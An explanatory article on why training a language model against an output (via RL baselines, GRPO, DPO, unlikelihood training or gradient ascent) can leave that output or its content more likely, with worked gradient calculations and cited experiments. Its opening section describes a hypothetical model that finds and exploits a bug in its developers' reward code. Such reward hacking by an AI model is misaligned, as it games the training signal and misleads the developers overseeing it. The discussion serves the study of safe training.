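# Why training a language model against an output can make that output more likely

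## What it means to penalise an output, and what could go up

After a language model has learned to predict text from a large collection of documents, developers train it further by rewarding answers they want and penalising answers they do not want. Penalising an output, such as an insult or a wrong solution to a problem, means training the model not to produce it. Developers expect this to make the output rarer, and it often does. Under some conditions, though, the penalty makes the output more likely, suppresses the exact wording but not the content, or leaves a memory of the text that a different prompt can bring out.

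Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, describes a practical case. A company trains a powerful model adversarially, looking for the model's worst failures and training against them. The model finds a bug in the company's code through random exploration and exploits it to get a higher reward. The engineers may not know how to patch the bug, but they can still train against the output that exploits it by feeding that output back into training with the lowest possible reward. Can this training teach the model about the bug?

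Penalising an exploit could make it more likely later, because the penalty is itself an update on the exploit's text, possibly repeated many times. A model's parameters change only through training updates, so an exploit the model found by luck would leave no trace in them if no update used it. Roger worries that the model could memorise the bug in order to avoid it, and later write the same bug into code in another context. He calls information that a model has acquired only from penalised examples "negative knowledge". He also points out that someone who can read the model's scores for each possible next token could extract such information by looking for abnormally low ones, even if the penalised output never becomes more likely.

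Whether the concern is justified depends on how a penalty acts on probabilities, and on which probability one looks at.

### Tokens, log-likelihood and the gradient step

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text it has produced so far. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. A program picks either the most likely token (greedy decoding) or one at random according to the probabilities (sampling), appends it to the text and runs the calculation again.

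The probability of a whole text after a prompt is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 make a text with probability 0.01. For long texts these products become tiny, so practitioners take the natural logarithm, called the log-likelihood, which turns the product into a sum. The log-likelihood in this example is −0.69 − 1.61 − 2.30, or about −4.6. It is zero for a text that is certain, and it falls without limit as the text becomes less likely. A drop of 0.69 halves the probability, whether from 0.8 to 0.4 or from one in a million to one in two million. The log-likelihood of a text can therefore rise a lot while the text remains too rare to turn up in any sample a developer reads.

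Training changes the parameters, the numbers inside the model (often billions of them) that determine the scores. The gradient of a text's log-likelihood is a list with one entry per parameter, giving how fast the log-likelihood changes as that parameter changes. A gradient step moves all the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the log-likelihood, or in the opposite direction to lower it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, gives the common shape of the updates in reinforcement learning, which in the notation of prompts and outputs is:

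change in parameters ∝ Ψ × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the model's probability of output y after prompt x, ∇ is the gradient, and Ψ is a score for the output's quality. The update makes the output more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if Ψ is negative. The negative gradient is the part of an update that lowers the log-likelihood of a penalised output.

A training step that penalises y also changes the probabilities of other texts, because the model uses the same parameters to compute the probability of every text after every prompt. The probabilities of all outputs after a given prompt add up to one, so if y becomes less likely, the other outputs after that prompt must become more likely in total.

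### Ways to penalise an output

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and a program or a second model scores them. Ψ is the score minus a baseline, which is typically some average of the scores, so an answer is penalised when it scores below the baseline. An answer with a reward of 0 is penalised if the typical answer gets 0.6, while an answer with a reward of −1 is not penalised if every answer gets −1. A developer who never gives negative rewards can therefore still penalise answers. Some algorithms also cap the penalty. In PPO (proximal policy optimization), which Lambert describes as one of the foundational algorithms, the penalty on a bad answer stops once the answer's probability has fallen by a set fraction since the model wrote it.

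*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt as its baseline. If one of four answers is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25. The right answer then gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, before the algorithm divides by the spread of the group's rewards. Every answer below the average is a penalised output, and all its tokens get the same negative number, including those in correct steps. If all four answers earn the same reward, each gets 0 and is not pushed in either direction.

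DPO (direct preference optimization) needs no scores, only pairs of responses to the same prompt: a chosen response and a rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* with this loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen) − log π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected) ] )

The reference π_ref is a frozen copy of the model, normally from just before this training. The developer sets the scale β, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Each fraction compares a response's current probability with its probability under the frozen copy. The gradient has one term that raises the probability of the chosen response and another that lowers the probability of the rejected one, and both get more weight when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. But the loss depends only on the gap between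 the two fractions, so the model can widen the gap while the chosen response becomes less likely along with the rejected one. This is called likelihood displacement.

Unlikelihood training penalises single tokens. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* to reduce repetition. In continuations written by greedy decoding, their baseline model repeated 43% of its word sequences, compared with 0.5% in human text. To ordinary training they added the loss −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of an unwanted token. The penalty's push on that token weakens as p approaches zero, so it is one of the gentler penalties on text that is already rare. *Pivot-SD* (2026), which trains models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, applies the same loss to wrong solutions, but only at selected tokens, because failed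 attempts often contain valid algebra.

Gradient ascent is the bluntest of these methods. It increases the loss that ordinary training reduces. For a text, that loss is the negative log-likelihood, so increasing it lowers the text's probability. The method does not also train the model towards a chosen response. It is mainly used for unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) applied it to passages memorised by models of 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They reported that it protected the passages from extraction with little or no loss of general ability.

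### Three things that could rise

"The penalty made the output more likely" can mean three different things, and no single measurement covers them.

In the narrowest sense, an output goes up when the same text becomes more likely after the same prompt. In the bug case, an engineer would measure the log-likelihood of the exploit given the original task before and after training. A small enough step along the negative gradient alone lowers this number, so a rise has to come from something else in the update. In DPO, the most likely cause is the training on the chosen response. *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples in Language Models* (Tuan and Wang, 2024) gives the pair "I'm doing great today" and "I'm doing great yesterday", which differ in one word. In its analysis, the probability of a token that two responses share rises in both or falls in both,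 depending on which response is currently more likely under the model. This is a simple case of gradient entanglement, the coupling that makes the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses move together.

Even when training lowers the log-likelihood of the penalised text, the same content can also return in other words. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a reweighted form of gradient ascent on a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, to make it forget private facts. One target was the sentence "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience." Training reduced the probability score for that answer from 0.98 to 0.06, and a score for overlap in wording from 1.00 to 0.20. But when asked in which language she writes, the model replied, "She mainly writes in English." Li, Wang and colleagues attribute this to the softmax, which makes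 probabilities sum to one, so probability removed from one output must go to others. They argue that it tends to go to outputs that were already likely, many of which are paraphrases.

This is one example under greedy decoding, and it shows only that a fact survived training. The paraphrase became the model's answer, but the fact itself was already close to certain before training and could hardly have become more likely. The example does show that a measurement tied to the wording misses the problem. Jang and colleagues counted a passage as forgotten once the model reproduced it no better than text it had never seen, but they judged this by matching tokens, so a fluent rewording would have counted as forgetting. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, says more generally that apparent success on standard metrics may reflect redistribution of probability rather than removal.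 Catching this requires sampling answers and judging their meaning, which Li, Wang and colleagues used another language model to do. In the bug case, the equivalent check is whether the model's new code exploits the same bug in a different way.

Roger's own worry is that penalising a text after one prompt could make the same text more likely after another. The exploit may stay extremely unlikely after the original task but still appear when a user asks for a list of weaknesses in the code. Roger suggests that a model has to store information about a specific text to give it an exceptionally low probability, and may use that information when given another prompt. He tested this with random passwords that a small model had seen only as penalised outputs, and found a small rise above chance. Measuring this effect requires prompts that differ from the training prompt and a comparison with a model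 that never trained on the text. Without that comparison, the effect can't be distinguished from an ordinary jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to do what its training discouraged). Roger notes that jailbreaks often recover material the model could already produce before the penalty, so they are probably not evidence that the penalty taught the model anything.

### What developers ordinarily expect

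People usually assume that a negative Ψ makes an output less likely, and that a model should never produce a text that appeared in training only with the lowest reward. The first assumption often holds. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) followed reinforcement learning on Countdown, a number puzzle, from a stage when the models were still too weak to earn the reward for a correct answer. Negative gradients greatly reduced the probability of all the tokens that the models had generated, including the one that ends a response, which nobody had meant to discourage. The models therefore went on writing after they had given their answer, and responses grew longer.

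An early success came from dialogue models. In *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, He and Glass (2019) listed 500 malicious replies, such as "you are stupid", and used a search algorithm to look for inputs that would trigger them. A reply counted as a hit if the search found an input after which the model gave the reply's words a higher log-likelihood than it gave the words of real replies on average. On two of the three datasets, even the reply's least likely word had to exceed that average. For each hit, they took gradient steps to lower the reply's log-likelihood, alternating with ordinary training on good dialogue, and then searched again for new triggers. They also held a second list of 500 similar replies out of training, and in some runs added 2,000 paraphrases to the penalised list.

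| Dialogue data | Hit rate, penalised replies | Hit rate, similar replies kept out of training | The same, with 2,000 paraphrases added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ubuntu | 16.4% → 0% | 12.6% → 2% | 0% |
| Switchboard | 27.8% → 3.8% | 27.6% → 13.4% | 2.6% |
| OpenSubtitles | 40.7% → 5.8% | 36.6% → 12.2% | 6% |

The penalty carried over to replies the model had never trained on, and penalising paraphrases strengthened the effect. Prediction of normal dialogue barely worsened on Ubuntu and Switchboard but got somewhat worse on OpenSubtitles. The one harmful side effect was that common words in the malicious replies lost probability everywhere, so He and Glass exempted "you", "i", "are" and a few others from the negative gradient.

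This is fairly strong evidence for the ordinary expectation, because the repeated search covered new prompts and the second list covered new wordings, but it has two limits. First, a hit rate counts only replies above a threshold, so a rarer reply could have become more likely while staying below it. Second, the malicious replies were short sentences in everyday words, many of which the models could already be made to produce, so the penalty could suppress them while teaching the models very little. By contrast, a model may never train on an exploit for an unknown bug except in the penalised example.

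## Calculating what one penalty step does to the penalised output

The penalties on malicious replies mostly worked as expected. A short calculation shows why a penalty should usually make the text it targets less likely, and what else an update must contain for that text to become more likely instead.

### One penalty on its own

The calculation compares the log-likelihood gradients of two texts. Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradient is (3, 1) for text A and (1, −2) for text B. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 3 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 1, which is the gradient inner product, written ⟨g(A), g(B)⟩. A small step along A's gradient raises A's log-likelihood. The same step also raises B's if the inner product is positive, lowers it if the inner product is negative, and barely changes it if the inner product is zero.

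A penalty step of size η on output y after prompt x moves the parameters by −η × g(y | x), where g(y | x) is the gradient of log π(y | x). When the step is short, the change in any log-likelihood is roughly the distance each parameter moved, times how fast the log-likelihood changes with that parameter, summed over all parameters. (This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the log-likelihood as a straight line over the length of the step.) For an output y′ after a prompt x′, this gives:

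change in log π(y′ | x′) ≈ −η × ⟨g(y′ | x′), g(y | x)⟩

To see what the penalty does to its own target, put the same text and prompt on both sides. The inner product of a gradient with itself is the sum of its squared entries, called the squared norm and written ‖g‖²:

change in log π(y | x) ≈ −η × ‖g(y | x)‖²

A sum of squares is never negative, so a small, isolated penalty step cannot raise the log-likelihood of the output it penalises. With η = 0.01, penalising text A lowers A's log-likelihood by about 0.1 and B's by about 0.01.

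This guarantee covers only the whole text after its own prompt. The same text has a different gradient after a different prompt, and if the inner product of the two gradients is negative, the penalty can make the text more likely after that other prompt. Individual tokens within the penalised text can also become more likely, because the update depends on the sum of their gradients. If one token has the gradient (1, 0) and the rest of the text has (−2, 1), the sum is (−1, 1). Penalising the text then raises that token's log-likelihood by η and lowers the rest by 3η, for a total loss of 2η. An engineer who checks only the log-likelihood of a whole exploit could therefore miss that its most important line has become more likely.

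### What the rule leaves out

A large enough penalty step can overshoot and make the penalised text more likely. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, currently at 1, and the log-likelihood of the penalised text is θ² − 5, which is −4. The slope there is 2. A penalty with η = 0.1 moves θ to 0.8 and the log-likelihood to −4.36, close to the −4.4 that the rule predicts. With η = 1.2, θ moves past the minimum at 0 to −1.4, farther from the minimum than it started, and the log-likelihood rises to −3.04.

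A penalty step can overshoot only if the log-likelihood curves upwards, as it does here. If a developer trains only the last layer, which computes the token scores, the softmax makes the log-likelihood curve downwards, so a penalty of any size makes the penalised output less likely. This is no longer guaranteed if the developer also trains earlier layers, but a single penalty is still unlikely to overshoot because fine-tuning typically uses small steps.

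The result also depends on the optimiser, the program that turns gradients into updates. Most developers use an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which divides each entry of the gradient by a running average of its recent size. If those averages are 3 and 1 when text A is penalised, the gradient (3, 1) becomes (1, 1). Its inner product with text B's gradient is now −1 instead of +1, so the penalty on A raises B's probability, where a plain gradient step would have lowered it. A's probability still falls, because dividing by positive numbers cannot reverse the penalty's effect on A. But Adam also carries over part of the direction of earlier steps, and this momentum can raise a penalised text's probability if the earlier steps were raising it.

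The other examples in the batch probably matter most. Each contributes its weight times its inner product with the penalised text, and a rewarded example with a large positive product can outweigh the penalty. In the GRPO group of four answers, the right one gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If every answer's squared norm is 1, the inner product of a wrong answer with the right one is 0.8, and that of two wrong answers is 0.5, then a wrong answer gains 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 from the reward on the right one. It loses 0.25 from its own penalty and 0.25 from the penalties on the other two wrong answers. The net change is +0.1 (times the step size), so the answer becomes more likely despite its below-average score. These values are invented, but they would suit wrong solutions that each copy most of the right one and make a different mistake.

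### Adding a chosen response

In DPO every penalised output has a rewarded partner, so the interaction between the two is part of every update. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out its effect. Write g_c for the gradient of the chosen response's log-likelihood and g_r for that of the rejected one. The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is:

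∇ loss = −β × s × (g_c − g_r)

Here s is a number between 0 and 1. It equals 0.5 at the start of training, when the model is identical to its frozen copy, and shrinks as the gap between the responses widens. A step of size η against this gradient moves the parameters along g_c and away from g_r. Applying the first-order rule to both responses, with C = η × β × s, gives:

change in log π(chosen) ≈ C × (‖g_c‖² − ⟨g_c, g_r⟩)

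change in log π(rejected) ≈ C × (⟨g_c, g_r⟩ − ‖g_r‖²)

The inner product appears in both lines, and this is the gradient entanglement that Yuan and colleagues named. Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the gap changes by C × ‖g_c − g_r‖², which is never negative. To first order, then, a DPO step on one pair never narrows the gap. What each response does separately depends on the size of the inner product:

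| Inner product ⟨g_c, g_r⟩ | Chosen response | Rejected response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller than both squared norms | Rises | Falls |
| Between the two, with ‖g_c‖² the smaller | Falls | Falls further |
| Between the two, with ‖g_r‖² the smaller | Rises further | Rises |

The worst combination would be for the chosen response to become less likely and the rejected one more likely. This would require the inner product of their gradients to be larger than both gradients' squared norms, which is impossible for any two gradients.

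Suppose the squared gradient norms are 4 for the chosen response and 1 for the rejected one, and the inner product of the gradients is 1.5. With C = 1, the log-probability of the chosen response changes by 4 − 1.5 = +2.5 and that of the rejected response by 1.5 − 1 = +0.5. The gap widens by 2, so the loss improves even though the rejected response has become more likely, and a developer watching only the loss won't notice the increase.

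That rise came from training on the chosen response, which alone would have raised the rejected one by 1.5. The penalty reduced this by only 1. If the norms are swapped, so that the chosen response has 1 and the rejected one has 4, the changes are −0.5 and −2.5. The chosen response would have gained 1 without the penalty, so here the penalty causes likelihood displacement over a single step.

Dividing the inner product by the lengths of both gradients (their norms, not squared) gives the cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1 and measures only how well the directions agree. Under DPO, the rejected response rises when the cosine is larger than the rejected gradient's length divided by the chosen one's. In the first example, the cosine is 0.75 and the ratio of lengths is 0.5, so the rejected response rises. If the two gradients are equally long, the rejected response can't rise, however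 similar the texts are. A rise requires the chosen gradient to be longer, which can happen when the chosen response has many more tokens. It is therefore worth checking for a rise when a short penalised output is paired with a long, similarly worded good answer.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, extended this to losses that weight the two responses differently. The outcome depends on the weight ratio, which is the weight on the chosen response divided by the weight on the rejected one. When the cosine is positive, both responses rise if the weight ratio exceeds the ratio of gradient lengths (rejected over chosen) divided by the cosine, and both fall if it is below the ratio of lengths times the cosine. Between these limits, the chosen response rises and the rejected one falls. In the first example, the limits are about 0.67 and 0.375.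 DPO fixes the weight ratio at 1, above the upper limit, so both responses rose. At a weight ratio of 0.5, the chosen response would gain 0.5 and the rejected one would lose 0.25. The range between the limits narrows as the cosine approaches 1.

A common way to stop the chosen response's probability from falling is to add ordinary likelihood training on that response, as CPO (contrastive preference optimization) does. This increases the weight ratio, so the chosen response's probability is more likely to rise, but the rejected response's probability is less likely to fall. Whether to add this training depends on whether the developer cares more about keeping the chosen response or removing the rejected one.

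These results all concern log-likelihoods. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) states the same condition in terms of probabilities. This multiplies each change by the response's current probability but doesn't affect whether the change is positive or negative.

### What happened on the summarisation data

Yuan and colleagues tested the theory on TL;DR, a set of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained two models with DPO for about 5,000 steps and tracked the average log-likelihoods of chosen and rejected summaries on an evaluation set. In both models, the two averages rose and fell together while the gap between them grew. On Llama-3 8B, both ended lower, within a plotted range of about −120 to −105. On Mistral 7B, Yuan and colleagues report that both rose overall, especially towards the end, within a plotted range of about −150 to −125.

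The Mistral result is the one that matters for a penalised output, but it is less clear than it first appears. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also compared nine losses on Mistral 7B in the conference version of the same paper, where they describe the chosen and rejected responses as both tending to fall under DPO and under R-DPO, a variant that corrects for length. A curve that drops early and climbs late could fit both descriptions, but it would be weak evidence that DPO leaves rejected summaries more likely than they were before training. It is better supported that chosen and rejected summaries moved together under all nine losses.

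A log-likelihood of −125 is a probability of about 1 in 10⁵⁴, so the exact summaries remain too rare to appear in any sample. A rise in their likelihood would still matter, because it would show that the penalty had failed to make this kind of text less likely, and the model might then write similar summaries more often.

Chen and colleagues also found these patterns with general instructions and with conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. On Pythia-2.8B, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, DPO and a related loss called IPO frequently lowered the probability of both responses, while CPO could raise both. The fairly low cosine in the CPO runs left plenty of room for the responses to separate, but the extra weight on the chosen response often pushed the ratio to the upper limit or past it, as the equations predict. DDRO, which scores the two responses in separate terms instead of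 using the gap between them, also failed to separate them on this model.

These measurements agree with the theory more on direction than on exact amounts. Chen and colleagues use their equations to predict the direction of change at a given moment rather than whole training curves, partly because the weight ratio fluctuates from batch to batch and under adaptive optimisers. In a small test in which GPT-2 labelled sentiment, Yuan and colleagues saw the chosen response become less likely although the inner product was within the limit for it to rise, so the first-order rule may be loose. A developer can still check the conditions with little computation. On Mistral-7B, Chen and colleagues found that the gradients of the output layers alone gave limits similar to those from the gradients of all trained parameters.

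DPO often lowers the probability of both responses because the rejected one often has the larger gradient, as Yuan and colleagues observed. This is the case in the second row of the table. One likely reason is that unlikely tokens have larger gradients. The derivative of a token's log-likelihood with respect to its own score is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it is 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99 and 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01. As training makes the rejected response less likely, its gradient therefore tends to grow, which pushes the chosen response's probability down harder.

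*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) explains the dominance of the rejected response differently. The derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability contains a factor of one over that probability, which grows without limit as the response becomes rare. This overstates the problem somewhat, because training adjusts scores and not probabilities. A rare token's probability p barely changes with its score, which cancels the factor and leaves 1 − p, which is bounded. The paper also argues, correctly, that driving the rejected response's probability towards zero can make the DPO loss arbitrarily small, whatever happens to the chosen response.

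### Why shared wording enlarges the inner product

The gradient of a response is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so the inner product of two responses' gradients is also a sum, with one term for each pairing of a token in one response with a token in the other. When the same word appears in a similar context in both responses, raising its probability in one usually raises it in the other, so the term is usually positive. Yuan and colleagues proved for simplified models that the inner product grows as the responses share more similar tokens.

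The terms for the words that differ can be negative. If a model gives two candidate words a probability of 0.5 each, one can gain probability only if the other loses it. The gradients of their log-probabilities with respect to the two scores are (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and the inner product is −0.5. The inner product can be positive if the model strongly prefers a third word, because both candidates gain when that word loses probability. In the sum over a long response, the other terms can easily outweigh a few negative ones.

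Consider the chosen response "Madrid hosts parliament" and the rejected response "Seville hosts parliament", treating each word as one token and ignoring products between different positions. The model finds the last two words less predictable after "Seville", so suppose their gradients are twice as long there but point the same way. One DPO step, with C set to 1, then has these effects:

| Word | Inner product | Squared norm, chosen | Squared norm, rejected | Change in chosen | Change in rejected |
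| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Madrid / Seville | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| hosts | 2 | 1 | 4 | −1 | −2 |
| parliament | 2 | 1 | 4 | −1 | −2 |
| Whole response | 3.5 | 2.5 | 8.5 | −1 | −5 |

The chosen response has become less likely as a whole, even though the model now prefers "Madrid" more strongly. All of the loss comes from two words that nobody meant to discourage. If the shared words had the longer gradients in the chosen response, the chosen response would gain 5 and the rejected one would gain 1, while "Seville" would still lose 1. A penalised output can therefore rise in log-likelihood even when its one wrong word becomes less likely. A developer should check which tokens account for the rise before concluding that a penalty has backfired.

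Tuan and Wang reached a similar conclusion. They found that where two responses differ, DPO raises the chosen token, lowers the rejected one, and barely changes the rest of the vocabulary, provided the model's predictions at that position are similar in both responses. The problem is limited to the tokens the responses share, which DPO does not update if the two responses are equally likely. *GAW-PO* (2026) applies this token-level view to training. It compares the gradient of each rejected token with that of the paired chosen response and with an average over all chosen responses. If the token's gradient aligns with either, the method protects the token from the penalty.

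## Tracing where the removed probability goes

When a DPO step makes both the chosen and the rejected response less likely, the probability they lose must go to other outputs. Which outputs gain depends on how the softmax redistributes probability and on how similarly the model represents different texts.

### Penalising a single token

The score from which the softmax computes a token's probability is called a logit. If token y has logit z_y, its log-probability is:

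log p_y = z_y − log Σ e^(z_j)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The derivative of log p_y is 1 − p_y with respect to the token's own logit and −p_j with respect to the logit of any other token j. A penalty moves the logits in the opposite direction, so a step of size η gives:

change in z_y = −η × (1 − p_y)

change in z_j = +η × p_j, for every other token j

The penalised token's logit falls, and every other token's logit rises in proportion to its own current probability, so the most likely alternative's logit rises the most.

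Suppose a model can answer a question with one of three tokens: the penalised wording, a synonym of it, or a different answer. One step with η = 1 has these effects:

| Answer | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalised wording | 5% | −0.95 | 1.2% |
| Synonym | 60% | +0.60 | 67.9% |
| Different answer | 35% | +0.35 | 30.9% |
| Penalised wording and synonym together | 65% | | 69.1% |

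The penalty made the penalised wording less likely, but it made the content that wording shares with its synonym more likely. The synonym gained 8 percentage points, of which 4 came from the penalised wording and 4 came from the different answer, whose logit rose by less than the synonym's. If training had only deleted the penalised wording and rescaled the other two answers, the synonym would have ended at 63%, and the shared content would have become slightly less likely.

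After a small training step, an output j other than the penalised output y gains probability if p_j + p_y is larger than the sum of the squares of all the probabilities, which is 0.485 in the example. The synonym gains probability because its total is 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65, and the different answer loses some because its total is 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.40.

The content becomes less likely when the different answer is the most likely output. If the synonym starts at 35% and the different answer at 60%, the same step lowers the shared content from 40% to 32%. With the penalised wording at 5%, the synonym has to start above about 51% for a step of this size to make the content more likely. The number of wordings that share the content also matters. If twelve paraphrases have 5% each instead of one synonym having 60%, the different answer is the most likely single output at 35%, and the step lowers the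 shared content from 65% to 57%. A penalty is therefore most likely to strengthen the content it targets when one wording of that content already has a high probability.

This calculation adjusts the logits directly. Training only the model's last layer changes the logits for the same prompt in exactly these proportions, but training the earlier layers adds effects that depend on how the model represents the texts. In a longer answer, the redistribution happens separately at each token, given the tokens before it.

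### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this shift towards the most likely output the squeezing effect. For a single prediction whose logits depend linearly on the parameters, they proved that a penalty lowers the probability of the penalised output and raises that of whichever other output was most likely before the step. They also describe how likely outputs tend to gain probability while unlikely ones tend to lose it, and how the effect tends to be stronger when the model already concentrates its probability on few outputs or when the penalised output is unlikely.

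The last tendency occurs even though an unlikely output has little probability to lose, because the boost to the other logits doesn't depend on the penalised output's probability. A penalty on an unlikely output concentrates probability. For example, if the penalised wording starts at 0.01%, the synonym at 63% and the different answer at 37%, a step with η = 1 removes less than 0.01 percentage points from the penalised wording, yet it raises the synonym to 69% and lowers the different answer to 31%. A penalty on a likely output spreads probability out instead. If the penalised output starts at 60%, with the alternatives at 35% and 5%, the same step lowers it to 42% and both alternatives gain.

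Repeatedly penalising text the model would hardly ever write can thus change its behaviour without any useful effect. This can happen in DPO when the pairs come from other models or from people, because both responses may be unlikely under the model being trained. DPO reduces the weight on pairs that the model already separates well. However, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, argues that this reduction is often too small for "easy negatives", rejected responses that are already unlikely under the model. Unlikelihood training largely avoids the problem because its penalty shrinks as the token's probability falls. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that many gradient ascent methods just reverse the sign of the learning rate, and so lack the convergence guarantees of ordinary training.

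Ren and Sutherland tested whether language models behave this way by training Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They used 5,000 preference pairs from each of two datasets, one of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness and one of general instructions. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-likelihood of the chosen response, the rejected response and many others, including paraphrases by ChatGPT, answers to unrelated questions and scrambled words.

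Under DPO, almost everything Ren and Sutherland tracked eventually became less likely. The rejected response fell fastest, and its paraphrases fell more slowly. To find where the probability had gone, they fed the model the chosen response one token at a time and recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at each step. The sum over the response rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. For a response of 100 tokens, the typical top-token probability would rise from about 32% to 53%. By comparison, ordinary training on the chosen responses raised their log-likelihood from −130 to −90.

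This is good evidence that the model's predictions became more concentrated. But each top-ranked token is predicted from the preceding words of the chosen response, so together these tokens don't form a text that the model would write, and the measurement can't show what kind of answer became more likely. It also gives no evidence that the model now expresses the penalised content in other words. The paraphrases of the rejected response became less likely too, probably because none of them was the model's most likely answer and because they resemble the rejected response closely enough for the penalty to affect them.

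Two further results support the explanation. When Ren and Sutherland trained longer on chosen responses before DPO, which made the model's predictions more concentrated, the likelihood of the tracked responses fell faster once DPO began. When they first trained on both the chosen and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely, the squeeze weakened. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to the ordinary model's in 69% of comparisons and Claude in 60%, although both had slightly favoured the ordinary model before DPO.

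### When the chosen response loses to a third one

The squeezing effect cannot explain every case of likelihood displacement. If the chosen and rejected responses are single tokens after the same prompt, the softmax terms cancel. A direct step on the logits then raises the chosen token's logit, lowers the rejected token's and leaves all others unchanged, so the chosen token cannot lose probability.

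In *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), the chosen token's probability fell during DPO. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to answer in one token whether it agreed. The experiment began with a pass of ordinary training on the preferred answers, followed by DPO on a single prompt with a single pair of tokens. This was repeated with ten different prompts. The table gives the largest average fall in the chosen token's probability during training.

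| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable gains by tokens with a different meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | None listed |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | None listed |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None listed |
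| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

Training models to prefer "Yes" to "No" moved much of the probability to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". But training OLMo-1B and Gemma-2B to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely. The results for Llama-3-8B don't include such a pair, but training that model to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" had a similar effect.

The cause lies in the earlier layers, which turn each piece of text into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding. The last layer stores another list for each token, called its unembedding, and computes the token's logit as the inner product of the two lists. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This raises the logit of every token whose unembedding points in that direction, regardless of the token's meaning.

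An invented example shows how training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. Let "No" be (1, 2), "Never" be (−1, 3) and "Yes" be (1, −2), where the second number roughly stands for negation. "No" minus "Never" is (2, −1). Moving the hidden embedding by that amount leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 5 and raises that of "Yes" by 4. The subtraction cancels most of what "No" and "Never" have in common, and the difference points away from negation. Razin and colleagues also proved that if the hidden embedding of the prompt stays fixed in this single-token setting, the chosen token cannot become less likely.

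In all these cases the chosen response loses probability and a third response gains it. Within any one pair, the penalised response almost certainly loses probability too, because DPO widens the gap between it and the chosen response.

### A score for finding the harmful pairs

For responses longer than one token, the hidden embeddings at every position matter. Razin and colleagues turned this into the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score. Let H_c be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and H_r the same sum for the rejected response. Then:

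CHES = ⟨H_c, H_r⟩ − ‖H_c‖²

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. If H_c is (2, 1) and H_r is (3, 1), the score is 7 − 5 = 2. If H_r is (0, 2) instead, the score is 2 − 5 = −3. The formula resembles the gradient condition under which DPO lowers the chosen response's probability, but it uses embeddings in place of gradients. The exact theory multiplies each pair of positions by a coefficient, but Razin and colleagues found that the coefficients are mostly positive and set them all to one. With this simplification, a developer can score a whole dataset by running the model over it once, without computing gradients.

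The score was tested on two preference datasets by running DPO separately on subsets of 512 pairs, chosen at five levels of the score from lowest to highest. On the general-instruction data, ranking the subsets by score exactly matched ranking them by how much the likelihood of the chosen responses fell. Chosen responses became much less likely after training on high-scoring pairs and more likely after training on low-scoring ones. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor the similarity of their final hidden embeddings predicted the drop in likelihood, so the pairs that cause displacement are not necessarily the ones that look alike to a reader.

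The score depends partly on length. Hidden embeddings of different responses nearly always have a positive inner product (over 99% of the time for Llama-3-8B on one dataset), so a long rejected response adds many positive terms. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response is often longer than the chosen one, and Razin and colleagues filtered data with a length-normalised version of the score.

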